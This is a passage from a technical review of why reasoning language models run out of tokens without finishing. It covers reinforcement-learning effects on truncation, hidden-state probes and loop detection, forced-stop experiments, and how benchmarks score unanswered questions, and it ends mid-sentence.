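Kojic and colleagues suspect that the smallest Qwen thinking models often fail to stop because they lacked reinforcement learning on their own attempts. The best support for this idea comes from *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model by Learning Diverse Chains of Thought Patterns* (2025), which measured truncation before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained models to imitate worked solutions from one of three datasets, then applied reinforcement learning. These are the shares of responses that hit the limit:

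| Training data | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCoTPool | 70.9% | 2.2% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| CoTP | 61.6% | 5.8% | 57.1% | 5.2% |
| KnowEdu | 82.3% | 44.7% | 85.7% | 45.1% |

Two of the models finished fewer than half of their responses before training and at least 94% after it. The third improved, but it still hit the limit in nearly half of its responses, and its response length kept fluctuating during training. So reinforcement learning can greatly increase completion rates, but the result depends on what the model learned beforehand.

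A more recent example is *PAEC* (2026), which trained a model with a limit of only 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of attempts hit the limit at first, but the share soon fell and stayed low. These figures cover only training problems at the training limit, so they don't show how often the model would finish harder problems with a higher limit.

These results are consistent with the length bias. When many attempts run out of tokens, most of the rewarded attempts finished, so training strongly favors finishing. When few attempts reach the limit, training favors finishing only weakly, and the bias can make wrong answers longer without making them unfinished. This second situation seems common. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that average response length settled at around 5,000 tokens in DAPO, which had a limit of about 16,000, and at around 9,000 in Light-R1, which had a limit of 24,000.

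A model's completion rate may rise because it has learned to escape loops, or because it has learned to reason more briefly and so finishes attempts that were merely slow. Neither *PAEC* nor the comparison of the three datasets separates these explanations. The light round of reinforcement learning that produced Phi-4-reasoning-plus left the looping rate almost unchanged, and in *Tricks or Traps?* loops made up a growing share of unfinished attempts unless the researchers used filtering. More reinforcement learning might therefore help the small Qwen models finish, but how well it worked would probably depend on the reward for unfinished attempts. A direct test would train one of those models under each of the three treatments and count its loops before and after, using the same problems and a length limit well above the one used in training.

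## Measurements inside the network: what changes before and during a loop

To count loops from the text, researchers have to wait for it to repeat. If the model's weights are downloadable, they can also record the numbers the network computes at each token and look for signs of a loop there. A loop under way is very easy to recognize from these numbers, but predicting early in a run whether the run will finish is much harder.

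### Probes and AUC

The 7B distilled Qwen has 28 layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of 3,584 numbers, the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from this list, such as whether the model is looping. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

Researchers choose the weights that best separate labeled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

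The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen looping example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC shows that the hidden state contains information that distinguishes looping examples from normal ones, but not that the network uses it.

### Repeated ideas before repeated words

Duan and colleagues traced loops mainly in the 14B distilled Qwen and Qwen3-8B. For each looping response, they averaged the final layer's hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In the examples they plot, the sentences began cycling through the same few clusters well before the text repeated word for word.

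The researchers interpret this as the model repeating ideas in new words, but the clusters may partly reflect tone. One contains both "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful", which could appear in work on almost any hard problem. Plotting runs that struggled and then recovered would show whether the cycling reliably leads to a loop.

Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping samples with 50 normal ones, counting words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe" that often begin a sentence when the model is uncertain. These words were most common just before the repetition began.

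Words such as "Wait" also received more attention. Attention is the set of weights that a network uses to combine information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Duan and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention on these words causes the loop. But if "Wait" appears twice as often, its total share of attention will tend to rise even if each occurrence gets no more than before. Being stuck on a hard step could also cause both the repeated use of these words and the loop.

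Loops of repeated digits seem to start differently. Duan and colleagues attribute them to long calculations that fill the recent text with a repeating pattern.

### What happens during the loop

Once the text repeats, the model becomes almost certain of each next token. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 give 0.008. Duan and colleagues found that entropy dropped sharply toward zero when a loop began. This is the self-reinforcing effect described earlier, measured in another way, since entropy has to approach zero as one token's probability approaches 1.

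They also compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, in successive cycles. In later cycles, cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, rose to nearly 1, and the distance between the states shrank to almost zero.

Some similarity between states is inevitable when the same token follows the same recent text. But the state barely changed from one cycle to the next, even though the full history grew each time and could have changed it enough to prompt a new approach. The model therefore faced nearly the same choice each time, which fits Pipis and colleagues' account of errors that persist from one visit to the next.

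Duan and colleagues attribute the loop's persistence to a V-shaped attention pattern. The model attends heavily to the first few tokens, almost regardless of their content, and to the most recent ones, but much less to those in between. When a loop fills the recent text with copies, the model relies heavily on them to predict the next token, which makes another copy more likely. Attention to the repeated text then rises further.

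This is plausible, but the V shape also occurs in normal text, so it can't explain why a loop starts. Duan and colleagues only observed the attention. Researchers could test whether the V shape keeps a loop going by blocking attention to the earlier copies and checking whether the model escapes.

The evidence about repetition in general is more direct. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), earlier work established that certain neurons help cause repetition. The paper's own experiments switch off such neurons, as well as induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. These experiments concern learning from examples in a prompt, not loops in long reasoning.

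### Recognizing a loop under way

Duan and colleagues trained linear probes to separate looping text from normal text in 12 models. Their AUC was at least 0.989 for every model and both kinds of loop. Such high values aren't surprising, because the hidden states change little from cycle to cycle.

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, provide a useful independent check, because they trained their probe on one set of questions and tested it on others. They split each response at its blank lines and counted a chunk as a repeat if a separate model rated it at least 99% similar to an earlier one. Once a run of repeats began, they labeled everything after it as looping. These are the results for the 7B distilled Qwen:

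| Questions | AUC, temperature 0 | AUC, temperature 0.6 | Repeats among later chunks, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.99 | 0.96 | 77% |
| MATH-500 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 22% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 14% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.98 | 0.97 | 43% |

The last column shows a problem with the labels the probe was meant to predict. On AIME at temperature 0.6, only 14% of the chunks labeled as looping were actually repeats. This may explain some of the drop in AUC to 0.80, but MATH-500 had a similar problem and its AUC stayed at 0.95.

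The column also qualifies Xie and colleagues' claim that models rarely escape a loop unaided. With greedy decoding, at least 82% of the later chunks on each of the four benchmarks were repeats, but at temperature 0.6 this model often went on to write something new.

### A warning before the text repeats

Duan and colleagues also used their probe to predict repeated statements before they began. After each sentence, the probe gives a score *x*ᵢ, and a method called cumulative sum (CUSUM) updates a running total:

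*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*).

Here *r* is the average score in normal text. The total grows when scores are above *r* and shrinks when they are below it. An alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for three to five sentences in a row, depending on the model.

For example, suppose *r* is −2, the threshold is 5 and the alarm goes off after three sentences with totals above the threshold. Scores of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 produce totals of 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the alarm goes off at the sixth sentence.

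The test covered eight models, each with at least 50 looping and 50 normal responses to LoopBench. The alarm went off before the repetition in 64% to 76% of loops, with an average lead of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal responses. When a single sentence above the threshold was enough to trigger it, the alarm caught 72% to 86% of loops but also went off in 40% to 62% of normal responses.

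Any alarm before the repetition counted as a success, so some successes may be false alarms that happened to come before a loop.

The false alarm rate is also surprisingly high. Duan and colleagues set each model's threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total in 50 normal responses set aside for this purpose. A new response of the same kind should have a total above even the highest of those 50 only about 2% of the time. Either the test responses differed from those 50, or the threshold didn't work as described.

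False alarms matter most when loops are rare. In the same study, the 7B distilled Qwen looped on 6.7% of AIME 2025 problems at temperature 0.6. If its detection rate of 74% and false alarm rate of 24% applied there, 1,000 responses would produce about 50 correct alarms and 224 false ones, so a system that stopped the model at every alarm would mostly interrupt normal reasoning.

### Predicting the outcome from the first tokens

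Oladri and colleagues tried to predict much earlier whether a run would finish. Using the rerun of their 200 AIME problems, they trained a linear probe on the layer 16 hidden state at nine points between 50 and 300 tokens. They compared it with a second probe that used only surface signals, mainly the entropy so far and how often short phrases had repeated.

The hidden-state probe's AUC ranged from 0.561 to 0.615, compared with 0.533 to 0.595 for the surface signals. The probe was ahead at eight of the nine points, with an average lead of 0.035. In a separate test of all 28 layers at token 150, layer 20 had the highest AUC, at 0.608.

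This is weak evidence. The nine points come from the same 200 runs, so they aren't independent. Oladri and colleagues ran a test that accounts for this and got *p* = 0.063. If the two probes were equally good, a lead this large would appear about 6% of the time, which is above the usual cutoff of 5%. Choosing the best of 28 layers also makes a lucky result more likely. The AUC for layer 20 also varied across the five parts of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.080.

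The scoring also raised the results, because the researchers replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so 0.42 became 0.58. With only about 40 runs in each test part, a probe with no information would average about 0.58 if they made this replacement in each part, or about 0.53 if they made it once, after averaging. This calculation isn't in the paper. The actual scores are not far above either figure.

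The problem number seems to be a better predictor than the hidden state. In the first run, problems 11 to 15 accounted for 41 of the 87 unfinished runs and 18 of the 113 finished ones. Simply predicting that these problems won't finish gives an AUC of

½ × (1 + 41/87 − 18/113) ≈ 0.66.

A signal with an AUC of 0.608 would also make a poor stopping rule. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that stopped half of the 76 unfinished runs would stop about 43 of the 124 that would have finished. Since 90% of finished runs were correct, this would lose about 39 correct answers, a third of the total. Oladri and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would need a much better signal.

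### Why recognition is easier than prediction

A probe can recognize a loop in progress because the hidden state barely changes from cycle to cycle. Predicting a loop at token 50 is harder, since the model has hardly started on the problem and any loop may be thousands of tokens away. With greedy decoding, the existing text determines the rest, apart from rounding differences. But working out where it leads could require almost the whole calculation, which the probe can't do because it only computes a weighted sum of 3,584 numbers.

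The CUSUM results fall in between. They suggest that the hidden state begins to look as it does in a loop before the words repeat exactly, perhaps because the model is already repeating the same ideas.

Better early prediction may still be possible. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe on the question alone to predict how long the reasoning would be before the model generated its first token. On MATH, a large set of competition problems at five difficulty levels, predicted and actual lengths correlated at 0.84. However, their probe had far more training examples, and a probe can predict length fairly well just by telling easy problems from hard ones. AIME problems cover a narrower range of difficulty, and a probe that predicts long reasoning won't necessarily predict a loop.

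### The rank of the end-of-thinking token

*SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how close the model is to choosing the end-of-thinking token, by tracking that token's rank among all tokens in the vocabulary. A token at rank *r* can't have a probability above 1/*r*, so at rank 1,000 the chance of stopping is at most 0.1% per token.

They describe four phases:

1. As the model restates the problem, the token falls to a rank beyond 10,000.
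2. As the model finds an approach, it recovers to about 1,000.
3. During the main reasoning, it moves between about 100 and 1,000, improving when a step seems complete and dropping back when the model starts to check or revise.
4. Near the end, it climbs steadily to first place.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the researchers also cut responses off at different points and made the model answer. Accuracy leveled off about 60% of the way through the reasoning, when the token's median rank was still around 1,000. On average, the distilled models tested could answer long before they were likely to stop. Measuring progress as a percentage requires a response that ends, so these results don't show how the rank changes in a loop. However, if the next repeated token has a probability of 0.999, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.001.

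Li and colleagues turned the rank into a stopping rule, which inserts the end-of-thinking token when

rank ≤ *t* × e^(−0.8*H*),

where *t* is the number of tokens so far and *H* is the entropy. At token 1,000, a rank of 1,000 is good enough if the entropy is zero, and about 450 if it is 1. The rule gets looser as the response gets longer, at least up to a cap, so its results don't show how much the rank itself contributes. Two related methods also use this token's standing. *ThinkBrake* (2025) stops when its probability comes close to that of the top token, and *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) treats a poor rank as a sign of low confidence in stopping.

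### Changing the hidden state

The probe results, the attention patterns and the rank curves are all correlations. Showing that something inside the network controls stopping requires changing it.

Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for easy questions from the average for harder ones. When they added a small multiple of this difference during generation, the models reasoned for longer. Subtracting it shortened the reasoning and raised the score of the end-of-thinking token much more than it changed the scores of random tokens.

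Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, ran a similar experiment on the 7B distilled Qwen, the model Oladri and colleagues used. In responses with correct answers, they compared hidden states before and after the point where the right answer became, and stayed, highly probable. Adding the average difference at layer 6 made the model finish sooner, and subtracting it prevented the model from finishing. The correlation between the amount added and response length was −0.60. Adding an unrelated vector of the same size had almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.09.

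Their results also show that a readable signal need not be a cause. At layer 18, the unrelated direction worked slightly better as a probe (AUC 0.78) than the direction that controlled stopping (AUC 0.76). The stopping direction was easiest to read at layer 6 but had its strongest effect on length at layer 18, where the correlation was −0.82. So even if layer 20 gives the best prediction of whether a run will finish, it may not be the best place to intervene.

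Making the model stop this way can hurt its answers. A moderate push at layer 18 shortened the reasoning by 31% but lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%. Jayabahu and Adeleke had more success when they trained the network to produce the shift itself, but only once it could already answer correctly. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the share of unfinished runs on AIME 2024 and 2025 fell from 31–38% to 6–9%. Finishing more runs hardly changed accuracy, which went from 51.2% to 49.2% on AIME 2024 and from 35.8% to 38.5% on AIME 2025.

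## Intervention experiments: what happens when the model is made to stop

Jayabahu and Adeleke got more runs to finish by changing the network's internal state, but accuracy stayed almost the same. A simpler experiment is to cut the reasoning off and make the model answer, to test whether an unfinished run already contained its answer. In each of two studies that searched unfinished runs for answers, about 40% of the runs had already stated the right one. The rest had stated a wrong answer or none.

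### How a forced stop works

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the forced stop and called it "budget forcing". When the thinking phase reaches a chosen length, the program inserts the end-of-thinking token and can add "Final Answer:" after it.

The method can also make the model reason for longer. If the model would stop too early, the program blocks the end-of-thinking token and adds "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after the "Wait" and finds three. Adding "Wait" raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains leveled off after about six "Waits", and blocking the token too often sent the model into loops.

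Researchers also use forced stops to track a model's answer as it reasons. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) records a forced answer after every reasoning step. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) uses a similar method to find the earliest point at which the forced answer is correct. It allows only 64 tokens for the answer, which leaves the model little room to continue reasoning in it.

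### Answers inside unfinished runs

*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Gemma 4 31B further trained on maternal and child health. The test has 217 pairs of similar cases with different diagnoses, and the model scores on a pair only if it gets both cases right. The model used greedy decoding, with a limit of 3,000 tokens per case. In 94 of the 434 cases it gave no usable answer, mostly because it was still thinking near the limit. A program then closed the thinking phase if necessary and asked for a diagnosis.

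In 75 of the 94 failed runs, the text already contained an explicit choice of diagnosis. The forced answer matched the last such choice in 67 of those 75, so the model had usually settled on a diagnosis but hadn't reported it. In one of the exceptions, the model changed its diagnosis from juvenile arthritis to bone cancer, which was a better answer.

Only 41 of the 75 stated diagnoses were correct, or 44% of all failed runs. Even so, forcing answers raised the score from 45.2% to 63.6% of pairs. The model scored 53.5% with thinking turned off, so reasoning appeared to hurt performance when missing answers counted as wrong, but to help once the model had to answer every case.

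More tokens would probably have helped much less. Of the 102 cases still without an answer at 2,000 tokens, only eight had one by 3,000. Nearly half of the 75 unfinished runs that stated a diagnosis explicitly chose it at least twice in their last 500 thinking tokens, compared with 4% of the runs that finished.

In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in pruned models, which have some of their weights set to zero to reduce the compute they need. They pruned 60% of the weights from the 7B and 14B distilled Qwens and tested them on the harder MATH-500 problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Of the runs that never finished, 41.4% for the 7B model and 39.2% for the 14B contained the correct answer. It typically first appeared after about 2,000 tokens, and the model then generated roughly 14,000 more without giving it as a final answer.

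These percentages are an upper limit on what a forced stop could easily recover, because the researchers searched for the correct answer, which a user wouldn't know, and the same run may also have stated several wrong answers. They also tested a larger token limit. On AIME 2025, the 7B model with half of its weights removed left 42.5% of runs unfinished at 16,384 tokens and 12.5% at 65,536, yet its accuracy barely changed. Many of the unfinished runs only needed more tokens to finish, but they mostly ended in wrong answers.

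With 60% of its weights removed, the pruned 7B model could still identify a stopping point. Nguyen and colleagues gave it correct AIME reasoning written by the original model, up to the point where the original had stopped, and it assigned the end-of-thinking token an average probability of 0.957. When it wrote its own continuation, however, it was much more likely than the original to repeat earlier paragraphs. With 70% of the weights removed, the token's probability at the stopping point fell to 0.036, so heavier pruning also damaged the model's ability to identify where to stop.

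If unfinished runs often hold an answer, some of the benefit of sampling a model repeatedly may come from getting any answer at all. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* found that repeated sampling helped most where single attempts had most often returned no answer, with a correlation of 0.72 across 14 comparisons. Qwen3.6-plus, which always returned an answer, gained the least. The paper suggests that prompting the model to finish each cut-off run could provide much of the same benefit with less computation.

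### Are 256 tokens enough?

Oladri and colleagues make the strongest claim that models reason for too long. They forced the 7B distilled Qwen to stop thinking after 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, then compared its accuracy with that of runs that could use up to 10,000 tokens in total. On 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500, accuracy barely changed from 256 tokens upward. They conclude that 256 tokens of thinking are enough for routine mathematics.

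There are two reasons to doubt this. The forced stop limited only the thinking, so the model could still write thousands of tokens of working in its answer. Also, the 95% confidence interval for the smallest sufficient limit on MATH-500 covers the whole range tested, from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

The comparison runs also had an unusually low score of 62.5% on MATH-500. *AlphaOne* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured 87.6% for the same model with random sampling and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Greedy decoding may have left some of the comparison runs looping without an answer. A forced stop prevents those failures, and that gain could hide the accuracy lost by cutting off useful reasoning.

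In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B partway through its reasoning on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. They then took the answer letter with the highest probability, which left the model no room to reason in its answer. If a run had already finished, they kept its answer.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Accuracy |
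|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| No early stop | 76.8% |

When Carlon and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning about a different question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points, so the answers did depend on what the model had worked out. The model and questions differ from those in the 256-token test, but the result shows how much a strict forced stop can lower accuracy.

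Oladri and colleagues found no token limit at which accuracy on AIME stabilized. They attribute this to the runs that never converge, but a forced stop ends the thinking phase in those runs too. It would be useful to know how many of the 87 runs that were unfinished at 10,000 tokens gave a correct answer when stopped at 4,096, but the paper doesn't report this.

### When truncated reasoning scores worse than none

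Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Chains* that cutting reasoning short can be worse than not reasoning. They tested four commercial models on competition mathematics with limits of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the tokens each model normally used. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% when told to answer directly and 17% when it reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% without reasoning and 17% with reasoning cut to 10%. Grok 4.1 was the exception, scoring 83% even at the 10% limit.

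Su and colleagues suggest that half-finished reasoning misleads the models. But they describe only a token limit, not an inserted end-of-thinking token, so many of the truncated runs may have had no answer. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored 0% at the 10% limit, which fits this explanation. Grok's high score could mean that it performs well with fewer tokens, or that the limit didn't apply to its hidden reasoning.

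*MamaReason* shows that missing answers can produce the same pattern. Its reasoning runs scored 8.3 points below direct answers at first, but 10.1 points above them once the researchers asked the unfinished runs for a diagnosis. Qwen3-14B also did better when its reasoning was cut off after 512 tokens than when it did no reasoning. Su and colleagues could test their explanation by counting the blank responses and adding a forced stop.

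### Does reasoning longer make answers worse?

Even with forced answers, accuracy often seems to fall as reasoning gets longer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows that this can happen without any answer getting worse. The usual graph shows the accuracy of the runs still in progress at each point. Runs on easy problems tend to finish early with correct answers, so the remaining runs are on harder problems.

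Suppose ten runs are still thinking at 2,048 tokens, and eight would answer correctly if stopped there. Six of those eight then finish, leaving four runs, two of which have correct answers. By 4,096 tokens, one of the other two has also found the correct answer. Accuracy among the runs still thinking has fallen from 80% to 75%, although one answer improved and none got worse.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Write *M*(*T*) for the accuracy of forced answers among runs still thinking at *T* tokens. For a later point *T*′, let *S* be the accuracy at the earlier point *T* of only those runs that are still thinking at *T*′. Then

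*M*(*T*′) − *M*(*T*) = [*M*(*T*′) − *S*] + [*S* − *M*(*T*)].

The first bracket compares the same runs at two points, so it measures how their answers changed. The second measures the effect of other runs finishing. In the example, *S* is 50%, so the two brackets are +25 and −30 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues forced an answer every 512 tokens on the harder MATH-500 problems and added up the changes from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens:

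| Model | Change in accuracy of runs still thinking | From changed answers | From other runs finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 points | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every row, answers improved among the runs that kept thinking. The 7B model had seemed to need only 256 tokens in the work of Zhou and colleagues, although they used a compressed version. The gains cover four intervals, and the group of runs shrank over time, so the 20 points don't measure the improvement of one fixed group.

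Models do sometimes abandon a correct answer. The researchers took 379 points at which the 1.5B model already had a correct answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, but at 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. Nearly half of the losses came from 12 points where the original run had also ended with a wrong answer.

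A forced answer can also be a poor predictor of the answer the model would reach if it continued. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a false remark that the correct answer was something else. The model was correct 32.2% of the time when stopped right after the remark, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost as often as without the remark. Stopping a run in the middle of a mistaken correction may therefore produce a wrong answer that the model would have gone on to fix.

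Zhou and colleagues used the answer key to calculate how accurate each model would have been if every run had stopped at its best point. Accuracy would have risen only slightly, from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7B model, or two more correct runs for each. Stopping at those points would also have saved 39% of the tokens. None of the practical stopping rules they tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

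### How much reasoning comes after the peak?

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) give a much larger estimate of wasted reasoning. They built OTBench, a benchmark for methods that decide when a model should stop. They sampled 16 runs for each question from six models and cut every run into steps of about 256 tokens. After each step, they made the model answer 16 separate times and recorded the share of correct answers.

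On average, 64.3% of a run's thinking tokens came after this share first reached its maximum, and accuracy was 9.03 points lower by the end than at that point.

| Questions | Thinking tokens after the peak | Drop in accuracy by the end |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 |

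Some of this drop is probably noise, because the researchers pick the peak after taking the measurements. Suppose a model's true chance of answering correctly is 50% throughout a run. With 16 answers at each of about 33 points, luck alone would produce a peak of around 75%, and accuracy would seem to drop by 25 points by the end. This calculation isn't in the paper. The effect is much smaller when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, which may help explain why MATH-500 has such a small drop.

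The share of tokens after the peak has a different problem. If every forced answer in a run is wrong, they all tie for the maximum, and the earliest is the one forced before any thinking. Taken literally, the formula then counts the whole run as reasoning after the peak. The same happens if the model always answers correctly without thinking, but then the reasoning was unnecessary.

On MATH-500, this study and the one by Zhou and colleagues roughly agree. Guan and colleagues found a drop of 2.82 points for the 7B distilled Qwen, close to the 2.5 points gained with perfect timing. Both results suggest that a good stopping rule would save many tokens on MATH-500 but correct few answers. The possible gains on GPQA Diamond and programming may be larger, but estimating them would require choosing the best stopping point with one set of forced answers and measuring its accuracy with another.

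### When the model keeps reasoning anyway

A forced stop works only if the model treats the inserted end-of-thinking token as the end of its thinking. Koh, Choi and colleagues found that models often don't (*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, 2026). They tested four models on five benchmarks with two methods for choosing when to stop. DEER stops when the model is confident enough in a trial answer, and DynaSoR stops when repeated trial answers agree. After the forced stop, some models went back to reasoning and later produced a second end-of-thinking token.

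In the case examined most closely, the 14B distilled Qwen on MATH-500 with DEER, the model never resumed reasoning after a natural stop. After forced stops, it rarely did so when DEER had removed less than 20% of the reasoning, but it did so about 40% of the time when DEER had removed more than 90%. On AIME 2024, when this model resumed reasoning, it typically wrote 4,674 tokens, including 22 "Waits", before the second end-of-thinking token, so the forced stop had mostly moved the reasoning into the answer.

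Koh and colleagues suspected that the inserted token received too little attention. To test this, they added a constant α to the token's attention score at every later step. Since attention weights depend on the exponential of the scores, α = 2 multiplies the token's weight by about 7 relative to every other token, and α = 4 multiplies it by about 55. They used α = 4 for the 14B distilled Qwen and α = 2 for the others.

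| Model and method | Resumed reasoning: before, after | Accuracy: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DEER | 2.2%, 0.1% | 42.5%, 48.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DynaSoR | 2.5%, 0% | 43.2%, 49.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 1.4%, 0.2% | 82.9%, 82.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, DynaSoR | 2.9%, 1.5% | 73.3%, 74.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DEER | 16.3%, 3.8% | 73.3%, 75.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DynaSoR | 28.4%, 13.0% | 74.0%, 70.0% |
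| QwQ-32B, DEER | 33.9%, 28.0% | 83.2%, 81.1% |
| QwQ-32B, DynaSoR | 22.8%, 14.8% | 84.2%, 80.3% |

The change reduced resumed reasoning in every case tested, so attention to the end-of-thinking token is part of the cause. The reduction was smallest for QwQ-32B, which produced a second end-of-thinking token in 60.3% of runs even when the researchers skipped its thinking phase. This suggests that the model learned the behavior in training.

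These rates probably miss some cases, because they count only runs with a second end-of-thinking token, and a model could resume reasoning without producing one. The 1.5B model's results suggest that this happened. Its accuracy rose by more than five points and its answers became about half as long, although no more than 2.5% of its runs had counted as resuming.

Stopping the extra reasoning can also remove steps the model needs. Among the 99 MATH-500 runs in which the 14B distilled Qwen had resumed reasoning under DEER, the attention change lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. In these runs, DEER had probably stopped the reasoning too early, and the model had finished it in its answer.

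A simpler fix, adding a short phrase before the inserted token to lead into the answer, worked about as well. It cut resumed reasoning from 16.3% to 0.1% for the 14B model under DEER, with an accuracy of 74.6%. Preventing the model from producing a second end-of-thinking token was worse than doing nothing. The average answer grew from 1,252 tokens to 2,189, and accuracy fell to 69.4%.

*AlphaOne* describes a related problem it calls "slow thinking inertia". The method first makes a model reason longer by inserting "wait" many times, after which the model rarely ends its thinking. Zhang and colleagues report that inserting a few end-of-thinking tokens doesn't fully solve this, so they had to replace every later "wait" with one. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, this raised the 1.5B distilled Qwen's score from 47.5% to 70.0% and the 7B's from 75.0% to 90.0%. Because the inertia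 followed their own insertions, this result is weak evidence of how often it occurs in normal use.

Resumed reasoning makes the 256-token result harder to interpret. The 14B model resumed most often when most of its reasoning had been removed, and stopping at 256 tokens usually removes that much. Even when a model doesn't produce a second end-of-thinking token, it can do the missing reasoning in its answer. With thinking skipped, the 1.5B model's answers averaged 2,138 tokens, compared with 769 after a full thinking phase. To find out how much reasoning a model needs, researchers have to count the reasoning in the answer too, or leave no room for it there.

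### Changing the prompt instead

Liu and colleagues tried to get answers by giving the model a stricter procedure from the start. Their structured prompt supplies medical reference material and requires the model to check each possible diagnosis against each piece of evidence, rule out at least half of the options, and write its conclusion on one line in a fixed format. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had left most cases unanswered under the plain prompt. With the structured prompt, its average score rose from 0.289 to 0.556 out of 1 for syndromes and from 0.212 to 0.482 for pathogenesis.

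The researchers then separated the cases that V4-Flash had answered in all three plain-prompt runs from the rest:

| V4-Flash's plain-prompt runs | Syndrome: cases, change in score | Pathogenesis: cases, change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 43, −0.085 | 32, −0.087 |
| Missed at least once | 157, +0.363 | 168, +0.339 |

The whole gain came from cases with missing answers, where some gain was almost certain because scores started very low. The losses may also partly reflect selection, because the first group includes cases that V4-Flash happened to finish three times in a row. But the structured prompt also lowered Qwen3-4B's scores by about 0.12 on both tasks, with the same token limit for both prompts. That model almost always answered anyway, so the prompt itself probably does lower scores.

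The prompt's share of the gain is less clear, because the structured runs also had four times the token limit. Liu and colleagues tried to rule out the larger limit as the cause by comparing run times. On the syndrome task, the fastest plain run to use up its 8,192-token limit took 66.9 seconds. They argue that any structured run faster than this must have used fewer than 8,192 tokens. In 17 of the syndrome cases with missing answers, all three structured runs were that fast, and the score rose by 0.464.

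This argument assumes the server ran at a similar speed throughout. By the researchers' estimates, it generated about 181 tokens per second in August and a little over 100 in the later tests. At the August speed, a run could generate about 12,000 tokens in 66.9 seconds. The later speed may have been steady enough for the argument to hold, but the timings alone can't show that it was.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the gain was larger in these 17 cases than in the full group, and they think a token-limit explanation predicts the opposite. But cases the model finishes quickly three times are probably easier, so higher scores there aren't surprising.

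Even with equal limits, the experiment wouldn't show that the original runs already contained their answers, because the structured prompt makes the model reason again from the beginning. Forcing the model to stop its original reasoning and answer would test this directly, but the testing program didn't save that reasoning.

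## Scoring the unanswered question: what each rule does to a benchmark result

A run that ends without an answer still needs a score. Most testers give it zero, some drop it from the average, and a few force the model to answer or report a range of scores. When many runs are unfinished, the choice can move a result by 50 points and change which of two models scores higher.

### The two parts of a score

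If every question counts, the overall score is a weighted average:

score = completion rate × accuracy when finished + unfinished rate × accuracy when unfinished.

In the second AIME run by Oladri and colleagues, the 7B distilled Qwen finished 124 of 200 problems and got 112 of those right. The grader also marked 5 of the 76 unfinished runs correct. The score is therefore

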